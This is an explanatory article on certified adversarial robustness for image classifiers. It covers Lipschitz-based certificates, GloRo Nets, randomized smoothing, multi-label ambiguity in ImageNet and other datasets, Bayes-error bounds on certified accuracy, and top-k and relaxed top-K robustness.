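# Top-k robustness, affinity robustness and other relaxations of local adversarial robustness

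## Local robustness, certificates and rejection

Local robustness is a safety property of classifiers, studied mainly for neural networks that classify images. A classifier is locally robust at an input if no small change to that input changes the label it returns. Relaxed top-k robustness, affinity robustness and related properties weaken this requirement for tasks in which one input can reasonably have more than one label. Their definitions and proofs build on those for strict local robustness.

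A neural network classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes one score, called a logit, for each label. The logit of label i is f_i(x), and the prediction F(x) is the label with the highest logit.

The property matters because a change too slight for a person to notice can make a network get an input wrong. Inputs changed in this way are called adversarial examples. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with provable guarantees, trace their discovery to two groups working independently in the early 2010s. An attacker can find such a change with little computation, but random noise of the same size rarely causes an error, so a network may pass every test with noisy images and still be open to attack. The main reason for wanting a proof of robustness is that many proposed defences worked against the attacks known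 at the time and then failed against better ones.

### The ε-ball

A proof needs an exact meaning for "small". The usual choice is the ℓ2 norm: square the change in each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root. All inputs whose distance from x is at most ε form the ε-ball around x. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, state the definition in one line. F is ε-locally robust at x if, for every x′,

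‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies F(x) = F(x′).

A common test value for small colour photographs is ε = 36/255, about 0.141, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. In a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 such values, an attacker can shift every value by about 0.0025, less than one step on the usual 256-step scale, or shift a single value by 36 steps. The guarantee covers both changes and everything in between.

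No useful classifier is locally robust at every input. Its prediction changes from one label to another at a decision boundary, and any input closer than ε to the boundary has a neighbour in its ε-ball with a different label. We therefore have to consider robustness separately for each input.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof, computed for one input, that the classifier is robust at that input. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network trained on heavily distorted images may be very hard to fool even though no one can prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because a simple formula gives the exact distance from any input to the decision boundary, but those distances may be tiny.

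Most of these networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Deciding exactly whether such a network is robust at a given input is NP-complete, and can take too long for larger networks. Fast certifiers use a one-sided test instead. The classifier is robust at any input that passes, but it may also be robust at an input that fails.

A certificate also doesn't show whether the label is correct. If a network classifies an image of a river as "highway" by a wide enough margin, the certificate proves that the network will classify every input in the ε-ball around that image as "highway". Proving correctness would require the true label, which nobody has when the network is in use.

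Certified classifiers are commonly summarised by two numbers on a test set. Certified accuracy, often called verified-robust accuracy or VRA, is the share of test inputs that are both certified and correctly labelled. The rejection rate is the share that the certifier cannot certify, for which the classifier returns ⊥ instead of a label. The two can add up to less than 100% because some inputs are certified but mislabelled. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) lists a certified accuracy of 22.4% and a rejection rate of 63.9% for a network on Tiny-ImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs in 200 categories. The remaining 13.7% of the test images, more than a third of those the network accepted, were certified but mislabelled.

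### From a lead in logits to a proof

Suppose the network predicts label j at x. Its lead over some other label i is f_j(x) − f_i(x), and the prediction can switch to i only if some x′ in the ball wipes out that lead. It is enough, then, to know how fast the lead can shrink as the input moves. A Lipschitz constant supplies this: it is an upper limit on how fast a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Let K_ji be such a limit for the difference f_j − f_i, so that for any two inputs

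|(f_j(x) − f_i(x)) − (f_j(x′) − f_i(x′))| ≤ K_ji · ‖x − x′‖.

Inside the ε-ball the distance is at most ε, so the lead cannot fall by more than ε·K_ji. If

f_j(x) − f_i(x) > ε·K_ji,

the lead stays above zero throughout the ball and i cannot overtake j. When the inequality holds for every label i other than j, the classifier is locally robust at x.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, had already used the relation between prediction margins and Lipschitz constants to compute a lower bound on the size of any perturbation that could change a network's prediction. Another test bounds each logit separately, with constants K_j and K_i, and requires f_j to exceed f_i by ε·(K_j + K_i). This test is valid but stricter than it needs to be, because it assumes that a single perturbation lowers f_j and raises f_i, each at its maximum rate. The change that lowers f_j fastest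 need not raise f_i at all. Leino and colleagues prove both versions and recommend the one that bounds the difference between the logits.

### GloRo Nets

The same three researchers built the test into the network itself. Their GloRo Net keeps the original logits and adds one more for ⊥:

f_⊥(x) = the largest value of f_i(x) + ε·K_ji over all labels i other than j.

If f_j(x) is larger than this, the network returns j, and the inequality above certifies the answer. Otherwise the network returns ⊥. The constants K_ji do not depend on x, so one can compute them once, after training. Certifying a new input then takes hardly more computation than classifying it.

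Take four labels with logits A 5, B 4.8, C 2 and D 1, and suppose that ε·K = 1 for every pair.

| Rival | Logit | Logit + ε·K | What remains of A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4.8 | 5.8 | −0.8 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ⊥ logit is 5.8, so the margin (the gap that remains after allowing for the largest possible change) is 5 − 5.8 = −0.8, and the network rejects the input because of B alone. No change within ε can lift C or D above A, so the same arithmetic proves that the top label is either A or B everywhere in the ball. A classifier that can return only one label or ⊥ cannot report this. The negative margin means only that the bound does not rule out B overtaking A, not that B can do so.

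The ⊥ output also changes what the network learns. During training ⊥ never counts as the right answer, so the network is penalized for rejecting a training image much as it is for mislabelling one. It can reduce the penalty by widening its leads or by becoming less sensitive to its input, which lowers the Lipschitz constants. Conventional training has no such penalty. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, Leino and colleagues computed upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant of more than ten million for a conventionally trained network and 15.8 for a GloRo Net. The conventional network's bound was too large for the test to be useful, and its certified accuracy was zero.

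### Bounding the constant layer by layer

It is impossible to find K_ji by trying every pair of inputs, so the usual method bounds it by working through the network one layer at a time. If one function stretches distances by at most a factor a, and the next by at most a factor b, their composition stretches them by at most ab. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the short proof.

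Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, carry the argument through a plain network of n matrices with ReLU units between them. Multiplication by a matrix M stretches distances by at most ‖M‖, its spectral norm, which is the matrix's largest singular value. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its factor is 1. The last layer computes each logit by multiplying the incoming vector with one row of the final matrix. The difference f_j − f_i therefore depends on row j minus row i, and the length of that vector limits how fast the difference can change. Multiplying everything together gives

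K_ji = ‖M_1‖ × … × ‖M_(n−1)‖ × ‖(row j of M_n) − (row i of M_n)‖.

The product of the layers' spectral norms is a valid upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but it can be much larger than the constant itself, because the direction that one layer stretches most may not be the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. A certifier that uses 4 requires a lead four times as large as necessary and rejects inputs whose label no perturbation in the ball could change.

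Leino and colleagues estimated the slack in the bound by searching for inputs at which the output changed as fast as possible. The fastest change they found was 83% of the computed bound on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet. Using the lower figure instead of the bound on CIFAR-10 would have raised certified accuracy from 58% to 64%. This is only an estimate of what a tighter bound might gain, because the search may have missed faster changes. On the same network, 69.2% of the test images kept their correct label under a standard attack, while 58.4% were correctly labelled with a proof of robustness. Some of the images that withstood the attack but had no proof are robust, and a better attack might change the labels of others.

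A constant computed only for the ball around one input can be smaller than a constant for the whole input space, but the certifier has to recompute it for every input. Leino and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of inputs that local constants can certify, some other classifier gives the same answers on that set and can certify all of them with a global constant. However, training may fail to find that classifier.

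A tighter bound would not make every rejected input pass. The input with logits 5, 4.8, 2 and 1 has a near tie between A and B, so it passes only if ε·K drops below 0.2, a fifth of the assumed value. A bound 30% lower would still leave a margin of 5 − 5.5 = −0.5.

Underestimating the Lipschitz constant is worse than overestimating it, because it produces false certificates rather than unnecessary rejections. Power iteration, the common way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too small. Tobler and colleagues also found bugs in the published GloRo code. They took a digit classifier with no robust training and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which does not meaningfully change the network's Lipschitz constants. The code then computed constants that were far too small and reported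 a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58. The researchers constructed adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the test images that the code had certified.

The bug affects networks with very small weights, which a model's publisher can create on purpose. The theorem still holds, but users also rely on the program. Tobler and colleagues responded with a certifier that computes sound bounds in exact arithmetic, and they proved its code correct with a program verifier.

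### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, the other widely used source of certificates, works with any classifier and requires no knowledge of its inner workings. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small shift of the input changes the mix of noisy copies only slightly, so a label with a large enough lead stays the most common. A larger lead lets the certificate cover a larger distance. The guarantee is probabilistic because the certifier estimates the lead from a sample. Experimenters usually accept a false certificate rate of around one in a thousand, and they may use as many as 100,000 noisy copies per input. In the comparison by Leino and colleagues, smoothing took more than ten hours to certify the CIFAR-10 test set, while a GloRo Net took less than half a second. Smoothing had higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10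 (64.2% to 58.4%), but the GloRo Net did better on Tiny-ImageNet (22.4% to 16.9%).

### Rejected space between every pair of labels

Strict robustness requires accepted inputs with different labels to lie more than 2ε apart, whichever method supplies the certificates. Leino and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie no more than 2ε apart, and the classifier is locally robust at both but gives them different labels. Their midpoint m is within ε of each, so robustness requires both F(m) = F(x₁) and F(m) = F(x₂). This is impossible because F(x₁) ≠ F(x₂).

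A classifier that answers only when it has a certificate must therefore reject a band of inputs along every decision boundary, at least ε wide on each side. Any path from an input accepted as class A to one accepted as class B crosses this band. A loose bound makes the band wider. The name GloRo, for "globally robust", refers to the resulting property of the whole input space, which is that no two inputs within a set distance of each other receive different labels, though either may receive ⊥.

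The belt does little harm if hardly any real images fall inside it, and training is meant to achieve this by moving the boundaries into empty regions. But where images of two classes lie closer together than 2ε, or where one class shades gradually into the other, the belt has to cover real images, however good the training and however tight the bound. Its minimum width is also the same for every pair of labels, so a classifier of satellite photographs has to keep the same minimum distance between annual and permanent crops as between either of them and open sea.

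## Why separating every pair of labels can be the wrong demand

Some images fit two labels equally well. A satellite photograph can show a highway crossing a pasture, and someone who has to give it a single label could choose either. Leino and Fredrikson argue that a classifier has no need to keep such labels apart. Spelled out, the reasoning has five steps:

1. Some images have two or more defensible labels.
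2. It is then arbitrary which of these labels the dataset records.
3. A good classifier gives all of them high scores.
4. Strict robustness leaves the classifier two options: reject the image, or prefer one label by a wide margin for no good reason.
5. An attacker who switches the prediction from one defensible label to another does no harm.

If every step holds, a rejection band between two such labels makes the model withhold answers without improving safety. There is good evidence that such images are common, but the claims about arbitrary labels and harmless switches hold only under certain conditions.

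### How many images have several valid labels

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each of the 50,000 images in its validation set has one recorded label, and several groups have since looked for missing labels.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) narrowed a pool of 19 image classifiers to six whose label suggestions still covered 97% of the labels that experts had given to a sample of 256 images. They kept the recorded label wherever all the models agreed with it. For each of the remaining 24,889 images, five people judged which of the suggested labels were present. About 29% of these images, or roughly 15% of the whole validation set, either showed several objects or belonged to a class with a synonym elsewhere in the list. The true share may be higher, because nobody looked for further labels in the other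 half of the set.

The most thorough relabelling so far is by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven annotators, gave them the classes in related groups so that nobody had to remember all 1,000, and had them draw a box around each object in all 50,000 images. They found that 33.3% of the images had more than one valid label, about 12% of the recorded labels were wrong, and 3.8% of the images showed none of the 1,000 classes.

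Other counts cover parts of ImageNet or its replica, ImageNetV2. The annotators for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) relabelled 625 of the classes. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues asked trained people to label 40,000 images from both collections. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) compares their rate for ImageNetV2 with a newer, higher one.

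| Source of the labels | Images | Share with several valid labels |
|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | ImageNet validation set | about 15% |
| Volkov and colleagues | ImageNet validation set | 33.3% |
| *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* | 625 ImageNet classes | about 40% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 1,000 images from ImageNetV2 | 34.4% |
| *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption* | ImageNetV2 | about 48% |

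The rates differ largely because the instructions differed. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object. They found that the labels then depended on how hard each annotator looked, since some objects covered a few dozen pixels and were recognisable only from context. They changed the rule to objects that stand out on first viewing, but attribute their high rate to the original, exhaustive approach. Their annotators also saw suggestions from models, which may have led them to add more labels.

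An image can also have several valid labels without any two of them being equally good. One photograph with the recorded label "computer mouse" also shows a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone, a sweatshirt and a window shade. All of these labels are valid, but few people would sum up the picture as "window shade". The share of images in which two labels fit equally well must therefore be lower than these rates.

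Images outside ImageNet can also fit several labels. The imSitu test set contains 25,200 photographs of activities, each with one recorded verb. For *The Demon is in Ambiguity* (2025), eight annotators added every other verb that applied, and the average rose to 4.7 verbs per image. This ambiguity comes from the vocabulary as much as from the picture, because one scene can count as several activities at once.

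### How arbitrary the recorded label is

ImageNet's makers searched the web for the name of a class and then asked people whether the class was present in each image. A photograph of a hammer beside a screwdriver was labeled "hammer" if the search term was "hammer". Volkov and colleagues conclude that when an image contains several objects, the label usually reflects the search term rather than anything in the image, and often doesn't name the most prominent object. Labeling the most prominent object would not settle every case, because people disagree about which object that is. ImageNet also has pairs of classes that mean the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "laptop" and "notebook".

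An arbitrary label can still be predictable. Beyer and colleagues tested this by comparing real networks with an imaginary one that picks at random from an image's valid labels. Among images recorded as "desktop computer", 87% also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard, so the random picker would match the recorded label only 29.9% of the time. Two of the best networks of 2020 matched it 71.1% of the time. A network could achieve that on one class by favouring "desktop computer" over "monitor" and "keyboard". But the best networks beat the random picker across the 253 ambiguous classes they examined, so the networks must have learned regularities in how the labels were produced.

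The newer labels point the same way. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, scores 91.33% against the recorded labels and 91.38% when Volkov and colleagues accept any valid label. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rises from 72.54% to 77.64%. If EVA-02 chose freely among valid labels, it should have gained much more. (The figures are net changes: the new labels also take away credit for reproducing recorded labels that were wrong.)

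A classifier can therefore learn a stable tie-break, which weakens the argument for relaxing robustness. If a network always prefers "desktop computer" to "monitor", it might be possible to certify that answer. But the accuracy figures don't measure the margin of that preference. If the tie-break depends on a faint cue, such as how the photographer framed the scene, a small perturbation may reverse it.

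### Whether both labels score high

The argument also assumes that a good classifier ranks all the defensible labels near the top. Beyer and colleagues found that the labels networks ranked second and third were valid far more often than chance would predict, but much less often than the label ranked first. They had thought these lower-ranked labels might be meaningless, because the networks were trained with a single label per image, which doesn't reward a second correct label.

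They also tried a training method that treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question, so one label can score high without pushing the others down. With 270 passes through the training data, a standard network's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 83.9% when any valid label counted as correct. The gain is modest and concerns only the top label.

There is better evidence that valid labels compete for first place. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites an earlier study in which nearly half of the apparent mistakes that models made on images with several labels were other valid labels. So the near tie that causes trouble for strict robustness does occur, but the top two labels of an ambiguous image aren't necessarily the two that a person would defend.

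### Rejection or a firm choice

In the earlier example, the logits are A 5, B 4.8, C 2 and D 1, and ε·K = 1 for every pair. A could be "highway" and B "pasture", with both labels correct. The network can certify "highway" only if its lead over "pasture" exceeds 1. Training could produce that lead by lowering the logit of "pasture" to 3.9. Nothing in the image justifies the lower score, but no theorem rules it out.

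A tie-break cannot remove the decision boundary. Suppose the network learns to choose "highway" whenever a highway is present. Photographs with a clear highway and a clear pasture now lie far from the boundary, and the network can certify them. But plain pastures must still be labeled "pasture", so the label has to change somewhere between a plain pasture and a pasture with a highway. The boundary has moved to images in which the highway is barely visible, and the band of rejected inputs has moved with it.

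Some datasets have no empty space for the band. Leino and Fredrikson illustrate this with an artificial dataset of points in a plane, where four classes overlap. An ordinary network can label all the points, but a strict GloRo Net has to reject inputs in part of the region where the data lie.

Even where a firm choice between labels is possible, it can mislead the user. A certificate for "highway" gives no sign that "pasture" was just as good an answer, so the user could easily read it as confidence in "highway" over all other labels.

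### When a switch between valid labels matters

Leino and Fredrikson point out that not all adversarial examples are equally bad, and give the example of a model that mistakes a leopard for a jaguar. The reason for leniency here is that the mistake is understandable, whereas in the satellite photograph of a highway and a pasture, both labels are correct.

Neither reason guarantees that a switch is harmless. Suppose a luggage scanner returns one label per bag and calls a guard if the label is "knife". A bag that contains a knife and a laptop has two correct labels. If an attacker switches the output from "knife" to "laptop", the label is still correct by the standards of any relabelling study, but the bag goes through.

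The problem is more serious when outputs are actions. Leino and Fredrikson use ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, as one of their test cases. If a left turn and a right turn would each avoid an approaching aircraft, either output is defensible, but an attacker who can switch between them from one moment to the next might keep the aircraft flying more or less straight ahead. Strict robustness is the right requirement here because the choice of turn, though arbitrary, should be stable.

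Whether a switch from one label to another does harm depends on how the classifier's answer is used, which the image alone doesn't show. Someone who knows the application therefore has to decide which pairs of labels the classifier may confuse, and affinity robustness takes that decision as an input.

### What label uncertainty costs a strict classifier

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, try to put a number on the loss. They start from the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given task. If p(k | x) is the probability that input x has label k, the best possible guess is the most probable label, and the Bayes error is

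β = the average over all inputs of 1 − max_k p(k | x).

It is zero only if every input has one certain label. Their Theorem 3 concerns the inputs without a certain label:

robust error ≥ the share of inputs for which max_k p(k | x) < 1.

Corollary 1 is for cases where we know β but not which inputs are uncertain. With N classes, the most probable label always has probability at least 1/N, so an uncertain input can add at most 1 − 1/N to the Bayes error. The share of uncertain inputs is then at least β divided by 1 − 1/N, which gives

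robust error ≥ β · N / (N − 1).

Suppose 10% of images have two equally likely labels and the rest have one certain label. The best guess is wrong on half of the ambiguous images, so the Bayes error is 5%. Theorem 3 gives a lower bound of 10% on the robust error. Corollary 1 gives the same bound if the task has two classes but only about 5.6% if it has ten, because it must also hold when the uncertainty is spread over many labels.

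The doubled penalty for ambiguity in Theorem 3 comes from how Zhang and Sun define robustness. They count a classifier as robust at an input only if its prediction matches every label that could occur there or nearby. When an image has two possible labels, a single prediction must miss one of them, so the classifier fails at that image however small ε is, even with no perturbation.

The usual measure of certified accuracy, given in Zhang and Sun's follow-up paper, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), is more lenient because a stable prediction has to match only the one recorded label. A classifier that stably predicts "highway" on every ambiguous image meets this standard on those whose recorded label is "highway". In the example, it loses 5%, the same amount that an ordinary classifier with no guarantee loses to ambiguity. If it rejects the ambiguous images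 instead, it loses the full 10%.

By the usual measure, then, ambiguous labels do not in themselves make strict robustness harder to achieve, provided that the classifier can learn a firm tie-break and the ambiguous images lie far enough from images with other labels. The difficulty arises when the classifier fails to learn a firm tie-break and rejects the ambiguous images.

### The ceiling of 67.49% on CIFAR-10

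Zhang and Sun acknowledge that certified accuracy, as usually measured, can exceed the limit in Theorem 3, and they give a different formula for that measure. For CIFAR-10, the formula gives a ceiling of 67.49%. They compare this with the best results from certified training, which they list as 53.89% in 2017 and 62.84% in 2023. Certified training builds a proof method into the training process. The comparison does not cover randomized smoothing.

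These figures use the L∞ norm with ε = 2/255, so an attacker may change every value in an image by up to 2/255. We can't compare them directly with the GloRo Net's 58.4%, which is for the ℓ2 norm with ε = 36/255. The corners of the L∞ ball are about three times as far from the original image as the edge of the ℓ2 ball, but the ℓ2 ball allows larger changes to a single value.

The calculation has four steps:

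1. Spread the label of each image evenly over its ε-ball. This blurs the distribution of each class, an operation called convolution.
2. Give each point in the blurred space its most probable label.
3. Count every point within ε of a change of label as lost.
4. For the remaining points, count whatever uncertainty about the label is left after the blurring.

Theorem 1 of the paper is meant to justify the blurring. It states that optimising for certified robustness amounts to fitting a classifier to the blurred distribution. The proof starts from the correct objective, which takes the share s of each image's ε-ball that has the right label and rounds it down to a whole number with the floor function. An image therefore counts as 1 if the entire ball has the right label and as 0 otherwise. The proof then treats the expression as an ordinary convolution, which would be valid only without the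 floor function. If 99% of a ball has the right label, the image should contribute 0, but after blurring it contributes 0.99.

Without rounding, the objective measures robustness to random noise rather than to an attacker, because it counts only how often a classifier is right after a random shift within the ball. The follow-up paper suggests that this difference matters, since allowing a classifier to be inconsistent on up to 10% of each ball raises the calculated ceiling for image datasets by more than 27% compared with strict robustness.

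The Bayes error of the blurred distribution is still a valid lower limit on the strict robust error, although it isn't the target of strict training. Rounding down never increases a number, so the strict robust error can't be smaller than the error on randomly shifted images, which in turn can't be smaller than that Bayes error.

The formula behind the 67.49% goes further than this and can be too pessimistic, as a small example shows. Let the inputs be points on a line, with ε = 1. Half of the data sit at 0 with label A, and half sit at 2.5 with label B. A classifier that switches from A to B at 1.25 is correct and strictly robust at every data point, because the two balls run from −1 to 1 and from 1.5 to 3.5 and neither contains 1.25, so its certified accuracy is 100%.

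Under the four steps, blurring spreads A evenly from −1 to 1 and B from 1.5 to 3.5. Every point between 0.5 and 2 counts as lost because it is within ε of blurred points from both labels. A quarter of A's blurred points lie above 0.5 and a quarter of B's lie below 2, so the formula gives a ceiling of 75%. The formula goes wrong because it allows for the perturbation twice. It moves each input by up to ε, then requires another ε of stability around the moved input.

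The 67.49% is therefore an estimate rather than a proven limit. It also depends on estimating how each class is distributed over a 3,072-dimensional space, which the available images cover very thinly. Zhang and Sun note in the follow-up that a classifier can exceed such a bound by overfitting the sample.

Even if we accept the ceiling, we can learn little from it about ambiguous labels. The Bayes errors that Zhang and Sun use for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, are between 3.1% and 5.2%, while the calculated loss for CIFAR-10 is about 32.5%. Most of that loss comes from the blurring and from points near a change of label, and both could occur in a dataset with no ambiguous images.

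### Separated images with ambiguous labels

By contrast, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) suggests that strict robustness should be achievable on common benchmarks without losing accuracy. A dataset is r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. The paper reports that four image datasets are r-separated with r far larger than ε, the perturbation size used in experiments.

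Separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. With two classes, let d_A(x) and d_B(x) be the distances from x to the nearest example of each class, and define

f(x) = (d_A(x) − d_B(x)) / 2r.

The classifier predicts B where f is positive and A where f is negative. At an example of class B, d_B is 0 and d_A is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. Moving the input changes d_A and d_B each by at most the distance moved, so f changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance. Any move shorter than r therefore leaves f above zero and the label unchanged. The same reasoning works for class A, so the classifier is correct and robust at every example.

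This undermines any claim that strict robustness must reject a large share of these images, but it doesn't show that their labels are right. Two photographs of highways crossing pastures can differ in almost every pixel, so they can lie far apart even if one is labeled "highway" and the other "pasture". When they do, the construction certifies each with whatever label the dataset records, even though the choice between the two labels is arbitrary.

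Zhang and Sun reply to the finding similarly. They argue that taking or compressing a photograph loses information, so some uncertainty about labels always remains. They cite CIFAR-10H, a relabelling of CIFAR-10 in which people disagreed on more than a third of the images. That figure may overstate the ambiguity, because annotators' slips and careless clicks also create disagreement. An image on which a few people out of many chose another label isn't ambiguous in the way the highway photograph is.

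Separation can also be impossible. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes duplicate images in ImageNet. ImageNet's makers had apparently removed duplicates only within each class, mistakenly assuming that two copies of an image can't have different labels. The distance between two such copies is zero, so no classifier can match both labels.

Networks with certificates perform much worse than ordinary ones. If accurate and robust classifiers exist, one explanation is that training doesn't find them. The function f above needs the labels of the images it classifies. On a new image it would copy the label of the nearest known one, which is a poor way to recognise objects. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that robust classifiers exist but that ones that generalise to new data are hard to learn, and that the amount of training data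 matters a great deal.

The rates from relabelling fit this explanation. The strict GloRo Net rejected 63.9% of its Tiny-ImageNet test images. About a third of full ImageNet images have several valid labels, and many of those have one clear favourite. The datasets differ, and Tiny-ImageNet's small pictures may be harder to tell apart, but ambiguity is still unlikely to explain all of the rejections. A weaker guarantee can also let a network accept images it had rejected because of inadequate training or a loose bound, so a lower rejection rate does not by itself show that the newly accepted images were ambiguous.

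### When a small change alters the true label

Strict robustness can also be the wrong demand when only one label fits each image, because a perturbation within the ε-ball may change what the image shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr et al., 2020) contrasts this with the usual kind of adversarial example, where the classifier is too sensitive and changes its prediction although the true label is the same. A classifier can also be too invariant, keeping its prediction when the true label has changed.

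Suppose a handwritten 4 has a narrow opening at the top. Tests on digits have used a distance of ε = 1.58, which allows an attacker to change nine pixels by half of their full range. In some handwriting, this could be enough to close the opening and turn the 4 into a 9. A classifier that is strictly robust at the original image must still label the altered image "4", and a certificate would guarantee this mistake. Certified accuracy is usually measured by checking the label only at the centre of the ball, so this case counts as a success. It does not under Zhang and Sun's stricter definition, which also requires correct predictions for the neighbours.

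The original digit is clearly a 4, and the altered one is a 9. The ball is the wrong size or shape because it contains images that people would label differently, and the direct remedy is a smaller ε or a different measure of distance. Allowing the classifier to answer "4 or 9" would avoid the certified mistake, but only by accepting "9" as an answer for a clear 4. Shrinking ε would not fix the highway and pasture example. It would narrow the rejected band, but both labels would still be correct at the centre of the ball.

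## What top-k robustness can mean

Benchmarks with many similar classes often use top-k accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the k labels with the highest logits. If a network ranks "pasture" first and "highway" second on an image labeled "highway", the prediction is wrong under ordinary accuracy but correct under top-2 accuracy. Raising k never makes the test harder, because a label in the top two is also in the top three.

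Top-k robustness can refer to several quite different guarantees. A certificate might prove that one label stays in the top k, or that the same k labels stay there. It might also prove that the set of top k labels stays the same for at least one k up to a limit K.

Logits of 5 for A, 3 for B, 2.5 for C and 0 for D are enough to compare them. Suppose the gap between any two logits can change by at most 1 within the ε-ball.

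### One label stays in the top k

The first certificate for top-k predictions came from Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*. For any chosen label l, their theorem gives a distance R_l such that, for every x′,

‖x − x′‖ < R_l implies l ∈ F^k(x′),

where F^k(x′) is the top-k set at x′. Their scores come from randomized smoothing, but the same property makes sense for logits, where a simple count can certify it. A label stays in the top k if fewer than k other labels can draw level with it or pass it. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes this count in certifiers against patch attacks, in which the attacker can change one small region of the image as much as they like.

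| Label | Logit | Labels that are above it or could get there | Lowest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | none | 1 |
| B | 3 | A, C | 3 |
| C | 2.5 | A, B | 3 |
| D | 0 | A, B, C | 4 |

B is certain to stay in the top three but may drop out of the top two. As with top-k accuracy, a larger k never makes the guarantee harder to meet.

The difficulty is choosing l. In their experiments, Jia and colleagues set l to the true label of each test image, and they define certified top-k accuracy at distance r as the share of images for which R_l is at least r. This is a sound way to score a classifier on a labelled test set, but Leino and Fredrikson object in *Supplementary Material*, the appendix to their paper, that nobody can apply it to a new image, because its true label is unknown. With k = 2, the example input passes if its true label is A and fails if it is B. The image and logits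 are the same in both cases, so they can't determine whether the classifier should answer or return ⊥. Strict robustness avoids this problem because its certificates never use the true label.

A certificate could use the predicted label instead of the true one, proving that the label ranked first on the original input stays in the top k. This is weaker than strict robustness and doesn't require knowing the true label. Leino and Fredrikson reject this option too. Top-k predictions are useful because any of the k labels may be right, so it makes little sense to protect only the first. If a network ranks "highway" just above "pasture", the certificate would keep "highway" in the top two but would let an attacker replace "pasture" with "river".

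This objection is weaker when one label matters more than the rest. The operator of a luggage scanner may care most that "knife" stays on the list. The theorem holds for any label, so the operator can set l to "knife" for every bag without knowing what is inside.

### The whole top-k set stays the same

To protect all of the top k labels, a certifier can compute R_l for each of them and take the smallest value. Within that distance every one of the k labels stays in the top k, which leaves no room for a newcomer. The result is top-k robustness: for every x′,

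‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies F^k(x) = F^k(x′).

For k = 1 this is strict robustness. For larger k one might expect something weaker, but the example shows otherwise.

| k | Top-k set | Smallest lead over a label outside the set | Certified (lead above 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {A} | 5 − 3 = 2 | yes |
| 2 | {A, B} | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | no |
| 3 | {A, B, C} | 2.5 − 0 = 2.5 | yes |

A strict classifier accepts this input because nothing can overtake A. A classifier that requires top-2 robustness rejects it because C might overtake B for second place. Leino and Fredrikson use a similar example to show that top-k robustness is not a relaxation of local robustness, although top-k accuracy is a relaxation of accuracy.

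Top-2 robustness isn't stricter than local robustness either. The input from the first section, with logits 5, 4.8, 2 and 1, fails the strict test but passes the top-2 test, because B leads C by 2.8. Each value of k tests the gap between places k and k + 1 in the ranking, and a wide gap at one value of k doesn't imply a wide gap at another.

A fixed k = 2 therefore suits images with exactly two good labels. A photograph of only open sea has one good label, and several poor ones may be nearly tied for second place. Such an image would fail top-2 robustness because of that near-tie, which has nothing to do with the good label.

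### Relaxed top-K robustness

Leino and Fredrikson's remedy is to let k vary from one input to the next. An input has relaxed top-K robustness, or RTK robustness, if it is top-k robust for at least one k from 1 to K.

This does relax the strict requirement. RT1 robustness is the same as local robustness, and a top-1 robust input also satisfies the condition for every larger K. The input with logits 5, 3, 2.5 and 0 passes with the set {A}. The input with logits 5, 4.8, 2 and 1 passes for K = 2 with the set {A, B}, an answer a strict classifier cannot give.

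An input may have several stable sets, each contained in the next. For K = 3, the first of these inputs has both {A} and {A, B, C}. Leino and Fredrikson describe such sets as "safe" to predict, and the smallest is the most informative to the user. If an input has no stable set, the classifier returns ⊥. They tested this on an artificial dataset of four overlapping classes. The strict network had to reject part of the data, but a network trained for RT2 robustness labelled the points as accurately as an ordinary network. Where two classes overlap, the RT2 network guarantees only that the label remains one of those two.

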